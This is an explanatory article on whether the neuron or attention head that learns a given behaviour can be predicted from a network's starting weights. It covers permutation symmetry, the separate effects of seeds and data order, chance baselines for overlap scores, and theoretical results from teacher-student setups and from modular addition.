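# Can we predict which parts of a neural network will learn a given behaviour?

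## Interchangeable units and what a prediction would have to say

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and each layer consists of many copies of one simple component. In the simplest networks this component is a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate layers of neurons with layers of attention heads, which copy information from selected earlier positions in the text to the current position. Before training, the neurons or heads in a layer differ only in their random initial weights. After training, many of them have distinct jobs. For example, one head may almost always copy information from the previous word, while another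 head in the same layer does not.

Researchers who look inside networks spend much of their effort finding out, after training, which component does what. If they could tell beforehand, from the random starting weights or from a copy of the network saved early in training, they could watch a behaviour form in that component, or try to choose which component learns it. These components are units, meaning parts of a layer that have the same form and could trade places, such as neurons, attention heads, or the parallel subnetworks (experts) inside some large language models. The first difficulty in predicting which unit will learn a behaviour is that units are interchangeable in a precise sense.

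Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves every weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Many models use a refinement, Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. Before the first step, training needs a set of starting weights, called the initialization, and a data order, which is the sequence in which the training examples come up. The software draws each starting weight in a layer independently from the same distribution, commonly a bell curve centred on zero. The starting weights and data order both usually come from a random number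 generator, and a number called the seed fixes its output. The meaning of "seed" varies in this literature, since it sets the starting weights in some experiments, the data order in others, and both in many.

### Swapping two units

The output of a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, for an input x, is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ is its bias, aⱼ holds its outgoing weights and σ is the fixed curve. Each neuron contributes one term. Exchange neurons 1 and 2, moving w, b and a together, and the same terms appear in a different order. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so f(x) stays the same for every x. That is the whole proof, and *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives it in this form.

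This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! orderings (479,001,600 for a layer of twelve), all of which compute the same function. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) extends the proof to deeper networks by chaining one reordering per layer. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention heads can also be reordered without changing the function. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, as those of units are, so their order doesn't matter.

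This matters because training treats the slots of a layer alike, as a small example shows. Two neurons with no bias or nonlinearity compute f(x) = a₁w₁x + a₂w₂x. The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The starting values are w₁ = 0.1, a₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.3 and a₂ = 0.5, so the output is 0.17, which is 0.83 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w₁ by 0.1 × 0.83 × a₁ and a₁ by 0.1 × 0.83 × w₁, and the same rule applies to neuron 2. Neuron 1 moves to w = 0.1166, a = 0.2083, and neuron 2 to w = 0.3415, a = 0.5249. If the two neurons' starting values are exchanged, the output is still 0.17 and the error still 0.83. Because the update rule is the same for both neurons, the step then produces the same two pairs of numbers in exchanged slots.

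Laurent and colleagues set out the general proof, which works by induction. The two runs start with the same units in a different order. Reordering a network's units reorders its gradient in the same way, so if both runs see the same batches, each update leaves them reorderings of each other. The argument also covers Adam if the optimizer's running averages start at zero, interchangeable weights share the same settings, and the stopping rule does not depend on the order of the units (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026, *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*). It does not hold if training treats particular positions in the network differently, as a fixed dropout mask does by switching off the same chosen neurons throughout.

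Two units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical throughout training. Swapping them doesn't change the starting network, so it can't change the trained one, which is possible only if they are still identical at the end. A layer of 256 neurons that all start identical therefore keeps behaving as a single neuron. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves that identical units stay identical under SGD with any batches, batch size and learning rate. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, checks the first training step on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between two units' gradients is 0.00 with constant starting weights and 0.16 with random ones.

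Symmetry breaking is the process by which units that could do the same job come to do different ones. Under the deterministic training just described, it can arise only from differences among the starting weights. The data order can affect which of those differences grow, but it cannot create one between two identical units. Units that start with different random weights may also become more alike during training. Chen and colleagues also found that the noise of small batches can pull neurons in the same layer towards becoming copies of each other.

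### Why the architecture cannot name the unit

Each weight in a layer comes independently from the same distribution, so reordering the units within layers gives a set of starting weights exactly as probable as the original. Training from the reordered weights gives the same trained network with its units reordered in the same way. Every trained network is therefore exactly as probable as each of its reorderings. Laurent and colleagues prove this, and Piven and colleagues give a shorter argument.

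Suppose training always leaves exactly one of the twelve heads in a layer with a certain job. Before the initial weights are drawn at random, each head has a 1/12 probability of ending up with that job. Studying the architecture, the dataset or the learning rate further cannot improve on 1/12, because the calculation already assumes we know all three.

Laurent and colleagues showed the symmetry by training tiny networks with two hidden neurons and plotting the output weights of 10,000 of them. The main cluster of solutions appears twice, once on each side of a mirror line. The pattern is much less clear with few runs. Piven and colleagues caution that the symmetry belongs to the underlying distribution, and a finite collection of trained networks need not show it. If one of twelve equally likely heads in a layer learns the behaviour in each run, there is about a 48% chance that some head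 will learn it at least three times in ten runs. Repeated appearances by one head in a small study are therefore weak evidence that it is more likely than the others to learn the behaviour.

The twelve heads are interchangeable only until their starting weights are drawn, because the draw gives each head different weights. In an ordinary symmetric layer, Bürgin and colleagues write, the initialization determines which neuron gets which feature; architectures that remove the symmetry, for example by freezing some weights at chosen values, can tie a feature to the same neuron in every run. A prediction for an ordinary layer therefore has to use the drawn weights or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from early in training, and it has to identify the unit by its weights. A rule such as "the head whose starting weights most favour the previous position" could work across runs with fresh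 starting weights, but "head 7" could not, because that head starts with different weights in each run.

Running training to the end trivially satisfies that requirement. If the starting weights, the data order and every detail of the arithmetic are fixed, training has only one possible outcome, so a full run "predicts" it perfectly. A useful prediction must take much less computation than the training run, or hold across data orders that nobody has chosen yet.

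### Which function, when, in which layer, in which unit

The equal-probability argument covers only units in the same layer. A head in layer 3 reads the output of layers 1 and 2, and layer 4 can read its output. Swapping it with a head in layer 7 generally changes the function the network computes, so the two heads need not be equally likely to learn a given behaviour, and sometimes they aren't. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies what followed it. In the usual circuit, it depends on another head that has already marked each position with the token before it. That other head must be in an earlier layer, so the induction head can't be in the first. We may therefore be able to predict the layer from the architecture even when we can't predict which head within it will learn the behaviour.

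Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about head numbering. Even among models with one architecture and one dataset, there is no intrinsic reason for head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job each time. He separates several senses in which two networks might have "the same" mechanism, among them its function, the time at which it develops and its position. Since the symmetry applies to one part of position and leaves the other alone, it makes sense to split position in two. That leaves four questions to ask of any claim to predict specialization:

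- Which functions will appear somewhere in the network?
- When in training will each appear?
- In which layer?
- In which unit of that layer?

After seeing a few training runs, someone may be able to predict quite well what function will emerge in the next run and when, but not which part of the network will perform it. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in small Pythia language models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds per size. He measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token at 16 checkpoints. Such heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in run after run, with the onset expected between 512 and 2,000 steps, and a single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model accounted for 95% of the variance. They emerged somewhat earlier in larger models. The position of the heads varied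 considerably more than the timing, both between seeds and between sizes.

Asking which unit will learn a behaviour also assumes that a single unit will learn it. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) define specialization strictly: one neuron in a layer accounts for all of a feature's variance, and the others stay inactive. They show that how the starting weights are scaled can determine whether this happens. Earlier work had attributed it to the fixed curve each neuron applies to its input, because networks with an S-shaped curve specialized and networks with a kinked curve, ReLU, did not. Jarvis and colleagues reversed both results through their choice of starting weights. When several neurons share a feature, there is no single neuron to predict, however much one knows about the network's starting state.

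### Three reasons why two runs differ

Two runs of the same training recipe can part ways because they have different starting weights, because they see the data in a different order, or because of numerical noise. The last of these comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel workers and may combine the pieces in a different order each time, unless the user asks for deterministic routines. A difference in the last digit can then grow over thousands of steps. (Rounding also means that the swapping argument above is exact only in ideal arithmetic, since reordering the units reorders the sums in the next layer.)

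Laurent and colleagues extend their equal-probability result to random batch order and nondeterministic gradients by averaging over both, so the architecture alone still can't be used to predict which of the interchangeable units will learn the behaviour. A prediction made from the initial weights can succeed only to the extent that those weights, rather than these other sources of randomness, determine the outcome. To test this directly, one can keep the initial weights fixed, reshuffle the data, and check whether the same unit learns the behaviour. Repeating a run with both the weights and the data order fixed then measures how much of the remaining variation comes from other sources, such as nondeterministic gradients.

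Many experiments cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 public training runs to the Pythia family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, but each seed sets both the starting weights and the data order. If a function sits in different places in two of these runs, no one can tell which of the two was responsible. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had to separate these effects in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a study of how traits pass from one model to another through unrelated data. At 160 million weights, they could use additional runs that keep the same starting weights and shuffle only the data, and they added two models that keep the same data order and change only the starting weights.

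Tang and colleagues also found that some released runs labelled "weight-seed" had the same starting weights and data order as the original model, although the label suggests new starting weights. These runs still ended up about as far from the original as runs with a different data order. Two runs with the same starting weights and data order can therefore still end up far apart, and a study that relies on a seed label should check the weights at step zero.

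### Measuring agreement between sets of heads

Often several heads share a function, and the comparison is then between sets: the heads that a rule predicted against the heads that got the job, or the heads found in one run against those found in another. A common score is the Jaccard overlap, the number of members that two sets have in common divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

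J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The ratio runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Piven and colleagues call it intersection over union and use it to compare the test examples that two classifiers get wrong.

A prediction's score means little unless we know what random guessing would score. If two sets of four heads are drawn at random from a model with 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), each head in one set has a 4/144 chance of being in the other, so the sets share 4 × 4/144 ≈ 0.11 heads on average. If they share k heads, their Jaccard overlap is k/(8 − k), which is 1/7 for one shared head and 1/3 for two. About 89% of random pairs share no heads and 10% share exactly one, and the average Jaccard overlap is about 0.016.

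That baseline is right only if the heads could be anywhere in the model. If the function always forms in the same layer or two, chance agreement is much higher:

| Four heads drawn at random from | Average number shared | Average Jaccard overlap | Pairs sharing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 144 heads | 0.11 | 0.016 | 89% |
| two layers (24 heads) | 0.67 | 0.10 | 46% |
| one layer (12 heads) | 1.33 | 0.22 | 14% |

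An overlap of 0.2 is more than ten times chance against the baseline in the first row, but no better than chance against the one in the last row. A researcher who compares it with the 144-head baseline may have shown that the layer is predictable without showing that the head is.

Because the heads within a layer are interchangeable, two runs with different starting weights will agree on the number of the winning head in that layer only at the chance level. This holds even if the winning head could be predicted perfectly from each run's starting weights. To test whether it can be, one has to hold the starting weights fixed and change the data order, or write down a rule, apply it to each new set of starting weights, and compare its picks with the heads that training produces.

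## How small starting differences decide which neuron learns a feature

To predict which unit will learn a behaviour, we need to know which property of the starting weights to look at. Theorists have made the most progress on this in networks with one hidden layer, where they can write an equation for each neuron and track how that neuron changes from its random starting weights to its final role. Many of these studies use an artificial task whose features the researchers choose in advance.

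### Students, teachers and the plateau

In the teacher-student setup, a network with fixed weights (the teacher) supplies the correct output for random inputs, and a second network (the student) trains to match it. Each teacher neuron counts as one feature. A student neuron specializes when its incoming weights line up with those of one teacher neuron, and researchers measure this with the overlap:

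overlap = (w · v) / d

Here w contains the student neuron's d incoming weights, and v contains the teacher neuron's. If individual weights have a typical size of 1, the overlap is 1 for perfectly matched neurons and about 1/√d for random ones, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. So before training, each student neuron is by chance slightly closer to some teacher neurons than to others.

In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla worked out how these overlaps change during training, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. The error stays nearly level for a long stretch, called the plateau, before its final fall. On the plateau every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron, so the student has learned only what the teacher neurons have in common. This state is unstable, and small differences between the overlaps, left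 over from the starting weights, grow exponentially until the student neurons take on different features.

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove how small starting differences decide which neuron learns a feature in the smallest case, where two student neurons are trained to match two teacher neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. The proof uses gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, and averages over all possible inputs, so the order of the data has no effect. When the student neurons' weights start small, both neurons turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons. They come close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The loss falls fastest there when the two student neurons separate, each moving towards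 a different teacher neuron.

In half of all random starts, the two student neurons begin on opposite sides of that halfway direction. Li and colleagues show that they then stay on their own sides, and that almost every such run ends with each student neuron matching a different teacher neuron. We can therefore predict from the starting weights alone that each student neuron will match the teacher neuron on its side. When both start on the same side, almost every run still ends with one student neuron per teacher neuron, but we can't use this rule to predict which student neuron will match which teacher neuron.

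A smaller initial separation mainly delays the split. Li and colleagues find that, under somewhat stronger conditions, the time to leave the saddle depends on the logarithm of the separation. For perpendicular teacher neurons, their formula gives an added delay of about 3.9 units of training time when the separation is ten times smaller, and about 7.7 when it is a hundred times smaller.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

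Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general method, which needs no teacher network. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose starting weights are all close to zero. A neuron is dormant while its weights are so small that it contributes almost nothing to the output, and active once they have grown. All neurons start dormant, and the method then repeats four steps:

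1. Compute the residual, which is the target output minus the combined output of the active neurons. In the first round this is the whole target.
2. For each dormant neuron, compute its utility U: scale its weights to a total length of 1, multiply its output by the residual, and average over the inputs. A neuron with high utility would reduce the loss if it grew.
3. Let each dormant neuron turn towards directions of higher utility while it slowly grows, and work out when its length would reach 1. The neuron with the earliest time becomes active.
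4. Adjust all active neurons together until the loss stops falling, then return to the first step. The remaining dormant neurons keep the lengths and directions they have reached.

The third step is easy to compute because dormant neurons barely affect the residual, and so barely affect one another. If r is a neuron's length (the size of its incoming and outgoing weights taken together), it grows according to

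dr/dt = η κ r^(κ−1) U

where η is the learning rate. The number κ counts how many small weights multiply together in the neuron's output. It is 2 for an ordinary ReLU neuron, which has one incoming and one outgoing factor, and 3 for a neuron that squares its weighted sum. A neuron becomes active when its utility, added up over time and multiplied by κη, reaches a threshold c that depends on its starting length r₀:

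c = log(1/r₀) if κ = 2

c = (1/r₀^(κ−2) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2

The length of a neuron's starting weights sets the threshold, and their direction affects how fast the neuron approaches it.

### A race with numbers

Suppose two neurons have equal and constant utility and start with lengths 0.011 and 0.010. With time units chosen to remove the constants, the growth law is dr/dt = r for κ = 2 and dr/dt = r² for κ = 3. When κ = 3, 1/r falls by 1 per unit of time for both neurons. It starts at 90.9 for the longer neuron and 100 for the shorter one, so the gap stays at 9.1. When the longer neuron reaches length 1, the shorter one's 1/r is 10.1, so its length is about 0.1.

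| Growth law | Time for the leader to reach 1 | Follower's length then | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| dr/dt = r | 4.5 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| dr/dt = r² | 89.9 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
| dr/dt = r³ | 4,132 | 0.024 | 41.7 |

Under dr/dt = r, both neurons grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays at 1.1 and no winner emerges. Under the other two laws, the larger neuron grows at a higher percentage rate, and a 10% lead becomes tenfold or fortyfold. The gap is wider still if both neurons start smaller. Under dr/dt = r², if they start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, the smaller neuron is only at 0.011 when the larger one reaches 1.

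In this example, the neuron that starts out longer always stays longer, so the starting lengths determine which one wins. But its lead stays small for most of the race. At time 80.9, nine tenths of the way through, the lengths are 0.10 and 0.052. Adding slightly more than 0.001 to the shorter neuron's length at the start reverses the result, but once the leader has reached 0.5, reversing it requires adding more than 0.4. The random batches used in real training constantly cause such disturbances, and experiments are needed to measure how much they affect the outcome in a large network.

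Two neurons with κ = 2 can still separate if their utilities differ. If both start at 0.01 and one grows 10% faster, the slower one is at 0.66 when the faster reaches 1. If both start at one millionth, the slower one is at only 0.28. Length matters less when κ = 2 than when κ = 3. According to the threshold formula, starting at 0.011 instead of 0.010 lowers the threshold by 2% when κ = 2, but by 9% when κ = 3. So for ordinary ReLU neurons with very small starting weights, a forecast should be based more on the neuron's direction than on its length.

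A large enough difference in starting weights can still affect learning. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports that multiplying one neuron's starting weights by five made it emerge first, ahead of the neuron the data would otherwise have favoured. In a diagonal linear network, however, each neuron receives only one input coordinate, so the neurons are not interchangeable. The experiment changed the order in which features appeared rather than which neuron learned each feature.

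Once the leader is active, it starts to reduce the residual, which lowers the utility of every dormant neuron pointing towards the same feature. These followers therefore slow down just as the leader finishes. Kunin and colleagues describe the same kind of race among the attention heads of a simplified transformer with no neuron layers and no nonlinearity in its attention, where each head has κ = 3. The data determine which pattern is learned next, which is the strongest one that no active head has captured, and the first head to reach its threshold learns it. Trott observed this split between what is learned and which unit learns it in language models, where the timing of a function was more repeatable than its position.

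Kunin and colleagues prove only for diagonal linear networks that their method matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero. They also compare the method's predictions with simulations of the simplified transformer and of a network trained on modular addition, and find close agreement on the order and timing of the drops in loss.

### Computing the winners without training

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one kind of ReLU network, it is possible to predict which neurons will become active without training the network. Its algorithm takes the training data and the starting weights, and returns the order in which the neurons will become active and the time of each activation.

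For each neuron, the algorithm first lists the training examples that initially switch the neuron on (make its weighted sum positive) and whose label has the same sign as the neuron's outgoing weight. The neuron's growth rate is the square root of the sum of the squared labels on its list, divided by the number of training examples. All neurons start equally far from activation. The first neuron to activate fits every example on its list. The algorithm then removes those examples from the other neurons' lists, and those neurons continue from where they were at their new, slower rates.

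Take four examples with labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, and three neurons with positive outgoing weights:

| Neuron | Labels on its list | Initial rate | Progress at time 0.8 | Rate after time 0.8 | Becomes active at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 1 | 1.03 | 82% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| B | 4 and 3 | 1.25 | 100% | (already active) | 0.80 |
| C | 3 and 2 | 0.90 | 72% | 0.50 | 1.36 |

Neuron B wins the first round and fits the examples labelled 4 and 3. Neuron A ranked second by initial rate, but it has only the example labelled 1 left to fit, so neuron C overtakes it. Ranking the neurons once by their initial rates would therefore identify the first winner correctly but put the next two in the wrong order. Getting the full order right requires stepping through the rounds, which still takes far less computation than training.

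Town and colleagues prove that training follows this schedule as the starting weights shrink to zero. In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm had given. This is the strongest result so far for forecasting from starting weights, but it requires restrictive conditions. The inputs must be mutually perpendicular, which is impossible once there are more examples than input dimensions. Training must use gradient flow on the whole dataset, so the proof does not cover the effect of data order. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must also start with equal length.

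### Starting scale and activation function

In all of these cases, one neuron can learn the feature alone only if the others are still small when it finishes learning. Jarvis and colleagues showed that the choice of starting weights can make ReLU networks specialize and networks with S-shaped activations fail to. They also worked out when specialization happens in a linear network with two hidden neurons, treating each neuron as a pathway from input to output. The network specializes if one pathway finishes learning before the other has properly begun.

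How fast a pathway learns depends on its imbalance, the square of its outgoing weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights:

λ = h² − w·w

This quantity stays constant throughout training. With suitably standardized inputs, the pathway's speed is governed by

k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the relation still to be learned. If s = 1, a balanced pathway has k = 2 and one with λ = 4 has k = 4.5. As the faster pathway learns, less is left for the slower one, so s falls for it and it slows down. Jarvis and colleagues varied both imbalances and found a sharp boundary between shared and specialized solutions. Raising the imbalance of the faster pathway favoured specialization, and raising that of the slower one worked against it. They also tested the idea in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Starting with a lower gain (a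 multiplier on the initial weights) led to internal variables that separated the underlying factors more cleanly, with about the same reconstruction error.

The activation function, the fixed curve each neuron applies to its input, still affects how many neurons specialize. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 4,096 hidden neurons on data from 25 clusters, where a different input direction determined the answer in each cluster. They counted an active neuron as specialized if its weights lay almost entirely along the directions belonging to one cluster. About 16% of active neurons met this test with ReLU and about 78% with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. But the ReLU networks had more specialized neurons in total, roughly 600 compared with 330, because they had about 3,900 active neurons and the GELU networks had only about 430.

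Zhou and colleagues find that the growth law itself depends on the activation function. They study wide networks that have already learned the parts of the teacher's function that need no specialization. After that point, the overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron grows at a rate proportional to its square for the S-shaped tanh curve and to its cube for ReLU. These are the second and third laws in the table above, so a small lead in overlap should widen strongly in both cases. With ReLU, a large negative overlap also grows in magnitude, and some student neurons end up pointing exactly opposite to a teacher neuron. If the outgoing weights are fixed, as they are in this study, those neurons stay in that orientation.

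### The same starting function, a different winner

One might hope to forecast the winner by running the untrained network and looking at what each neuron outputs. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, shows that this cannot work in general. Multiply a ReLU neuron's outgoing weight by 4 and divide its incoming weights by 4, and its contribution to the output is the same for every input. Its training is not the same. The gradient on the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, and a given step turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. The speed at which the neuron's direction turns is therefore proportional to

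outgoing weight / length of incoming weights

A neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 and an incoming weight vector of length 0.5 has an outgoing-to-incoming ratio of 4. Swapping the two values gives a ratio of 0.25. Both neurons compute the same function, but the first neuron's incoming weight vector changes direction sixteen times as fast.

Wang uses this freedom to choose which neuron learns the feature. Eight student neurons, which start with identical directions and contributions, are trained to match one teacher neuron. In the first version, all eight also have the same ratio of outgoing to incoming weight. They stay identical as they turn towards the teacher neuron, and each ends up supplying an eighth of the output. In the second version, one neuron has a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven have the reverse. That one neuron learns the feature, and the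 contributions of the other seven shrink to zero. Both networks end up computing the same function. Giving the large outgoing weight and small incoming weights to a different neuron makes that neuron learn the feature instead, without changing what the network computes at the start.

The other seven neurons never catch up because the winner removes the error that would have turned them. Wang proves that once the winner is close to the teacher neuron, the loss falls exponentially and the others can turn only slightly more. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a starting direction within 60 degrees of the teacher neuron, and a sufficiently large imbalance. The result also extends to gradient descent with small steps. In experiments with two features and student neurons that did not start as copies, changing only the ratios again changed which neuron learned which feature.

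The imbalance in Wang's main example is so extreme that, at the start, the chosen neuron turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others would under the same error. Ordinary networks are much closer to balance. Town and colleagues cite earlier work finding that Xavier initialization, a common way to set starting weights, is approximately balanced. Still, a forecast based only on each neuron's output at step zero could not distinguish the eight neurons, so it could do no better than a one-in-eight guess. The weights themselves, or their gradients at the first step, do distinguish them.

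### Where the theory stops

Nearly all of these results need starting weights far smaller than usual. Such small weights keep the neurons from interfering with one another until one of them wins, and they produce a loss curve with visible steps. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no such steps, but suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small ones.

Prediction is also harder in deeper networks, because a neuron's usefulness depends on what the layers before and after it have learned so far, not only on its own weights and a shared residual. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a stepwise account of all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) covers only the first departure from small starting weights, and describes even its timing as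 unclear in earlier work.

The calculations also require the features to be known. An overlap is defined only relative to a teacher neuron, and nobody has a list of teacher neurons for a language model. Zhou and colleagues describe recognising these stages of learning without a known teacher as a challenge for future work.

Even when the teacher network is known, student neurons need not match its neurons one to one. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) considers students with at least as many neurons as the teacher. For networks with one hidden layer, it proves that once the gradient is zero on every example, each teacher neuron that the student can detect has at least one student neuron aligned with it. Several student neurons may align with the same teacher neuron, and those aligned with none contribute nothing, under conditions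 on the data and the weights. The theorem describes the end of training and doesn't predict which student neurons will end up in which group.

Zhou and colleagues also find that several student neurons can align with the same teacher neuron early in specialization, before the final assignment is settled. They estimate when specialization begins from the largest overlap on the plateau, when the student has already learned a good deal. This estimate does not show that the teacher neuron closest to a student neuron at the start of training is still the closest by then.

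Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, tested whether initial similarity predicts successful training. With one student neuron and one teacher neuron, success depended strongly on the angle between them at the start. Student neurons that began too far away turned further away, and none that began with the wrong sign of outgoing weight ever matched the teacher neuron. This experiment can't show which neuron will learn a feature, because it has only one student neuron. In their two-neuron case, some starting angles led both student neurons to the same teacher neuron and left the other teacher neuron unmatched. To test whether initial overlap predicts these matches, one would record each student neuron's overlap with every teacher neuron before training, then count how often it finally matches the one it overlapped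 with most.

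## Modular addition: reading the winner from the starting weights

In the teacher-student setup, researchers know the features because they built the teacher. They also know the features for modular addition, a small arithmetic task, because networks trained on it repeatedly learn the same family of features. They can write this family down mathematically and look for each feature in the random starting weights before training begins.

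Addition modulo p adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracts p if the total is p or more, as on a clock with p hours. With p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 4. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers for p = 23. Each neuron has 23 incoming weights, one per number, and 23 outgoing weights, one per possible answer. Given 15 and 12, a neuron adds its incoming weights for those two numbers and applies its activation function. Its outgoing weights then turn the result into a score for each answer.

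A neuron's starting weights look like noise. After training, its 23 incoming weights, plotted in order from 0 to 22, trace a cosine wave, and so do its outgoing weights. The two waves have the same frequency k, the number of full cycles each makes across the 23 numbers. Together, the 512 neurons cover all 11 possible frequencies.

### How waves add numbers

Let ω = 2πk/23, and suppose a neuron's incoming weight for the number j is cos(ωj + φ), where the phase φ says how far the wave is shifted. The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares its sum instead of applying ReLU. Squaring cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) produces, among other terms,

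2 cos(ωx + φ) cos(ωy + φ) = cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ) + cos(ω(x − y))

The first term on the right depends only on the sum x + y. Adding 23 to the sum shifts this term by a whole number of cycles, which leaves it unchanged, so the network needs no separate "subtract 23" step. The term has phase 2φ, so if the outgoing weights are cos(ωj + ψ) with ψ = 2φ, multiplying the two waves gives a term proportional to cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest when j is the correct answer. In the trained network, ψ is consistently twice φ across neurons.

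Each neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on its own φ. These cancel when neurons of the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle. Adding the contributions of all 11 frequencies sharpens the peak at the correct answer. For a perfectly even spread, the formula that He and colleagues derive gives the correct answer a score of 10.5, in suitable units. The two wrong answers 2x and 2y (modulo 23) score 4.75, and all the others score −1.

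### Eleven frequencies in every neuron

Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one of each frequency, with suitable magnitudes and phases. A standard calculation, the discrete Fourier transform, finds them. An untrained neuron therefore already contains all 11 frequencies, and training makes one of them dominant. For each frequency, four numbers describe the neuron's starting state: the magnitude α and phase φ of its incoming wave, and the magnitude β and phase ψ of its outgoing wave. The phases matter through a single quantity, the phase difference

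D = 2φ − ψ

At D = 0 the two waves fit together as the task requires, and at D = 180° the neuron lowers the correct answer's score.

He and colleagues derive how these numbers change early in training, when the weights are so small that the network gives all answers nearly the same score. In that stage neurons barely affect one another, and neither do the frequencies inside a neuron. Each frequency follows

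dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The plus sign in the last line comes from the paper's derivation; the main text has a minus.) Growth follows cos D, so it is fastest at D = 0, zero at 90° and negative beyond that. Rotation follows sin D and always moves D towards zero. The two effects reinforce each other, since a better-aligned wave grows faster and a larger wave aligns faster.

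Take frequencies 3 and 7 in one neuron. Both start with α = β = 1, in units of the starting magnitude, but D is 20° for frequency 3 and 60° for frequency 7. One unit of time is 1 divided by p times the starting magnitude. Solving the equations gives:

| Time | Frequency 3: β | Frequency 3: D | Frequency 7: β | Frequency 7: D | Ratio of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20° | 1 | 60° | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | 6° | 1.22 | 21° | 1.08 |
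| 0.4 | 2.26 | 1° | 1.91 | 4° | 1.19 |
| 0.578 | 10 | under 1° | 5.2 | under 1° | 1.9 |
| 0.624 | 100 | under 1° | 9.7 | under 1° | 10 |

By time 0.4 the phases are almost aligned for both frequencies, and frequency 3 leads by only 19%. After that the lead widens because larger waves grow at a higher percentage rate, as in the race between two neurons under dr/dt = r². The lead reaches tenfold only once frequency 3 has grown a hundredfold. The equations hold only while the weights are small, so the starting weights must be tiny for the race to finish while the equations still apply.

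If we raise both starting magnitudes of frequency 7 by 10% and leave the phases alone, frequency 7 wins, reaching 100 when frequency 3 is at 25. A magnitude advantage of about 7% is enough to cancel the 40° difference in D. Ordinary random weights produce much larger differences in magnitude. Across the waves in a list of independent random weights, the standard deviation of the magnitude is about half its mean. If these equations are a fair guide, a forecast from ordinary starting weights should count magnitude at least as heavily as phase.

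### What is proved, and what He and colleagues observed

The theorem covers only the effect of phase, because He and colleagues give all of a neuron's frequencies the same starting magnitude. They prove that, with high probability, the frequency whose D starts closest to zero comes to dominate. The proof describes the early stage of training and assumes very small starting weights and neurons that square their summed inputs. It also assumes gradient flow on all pairs, so data order has no effect.

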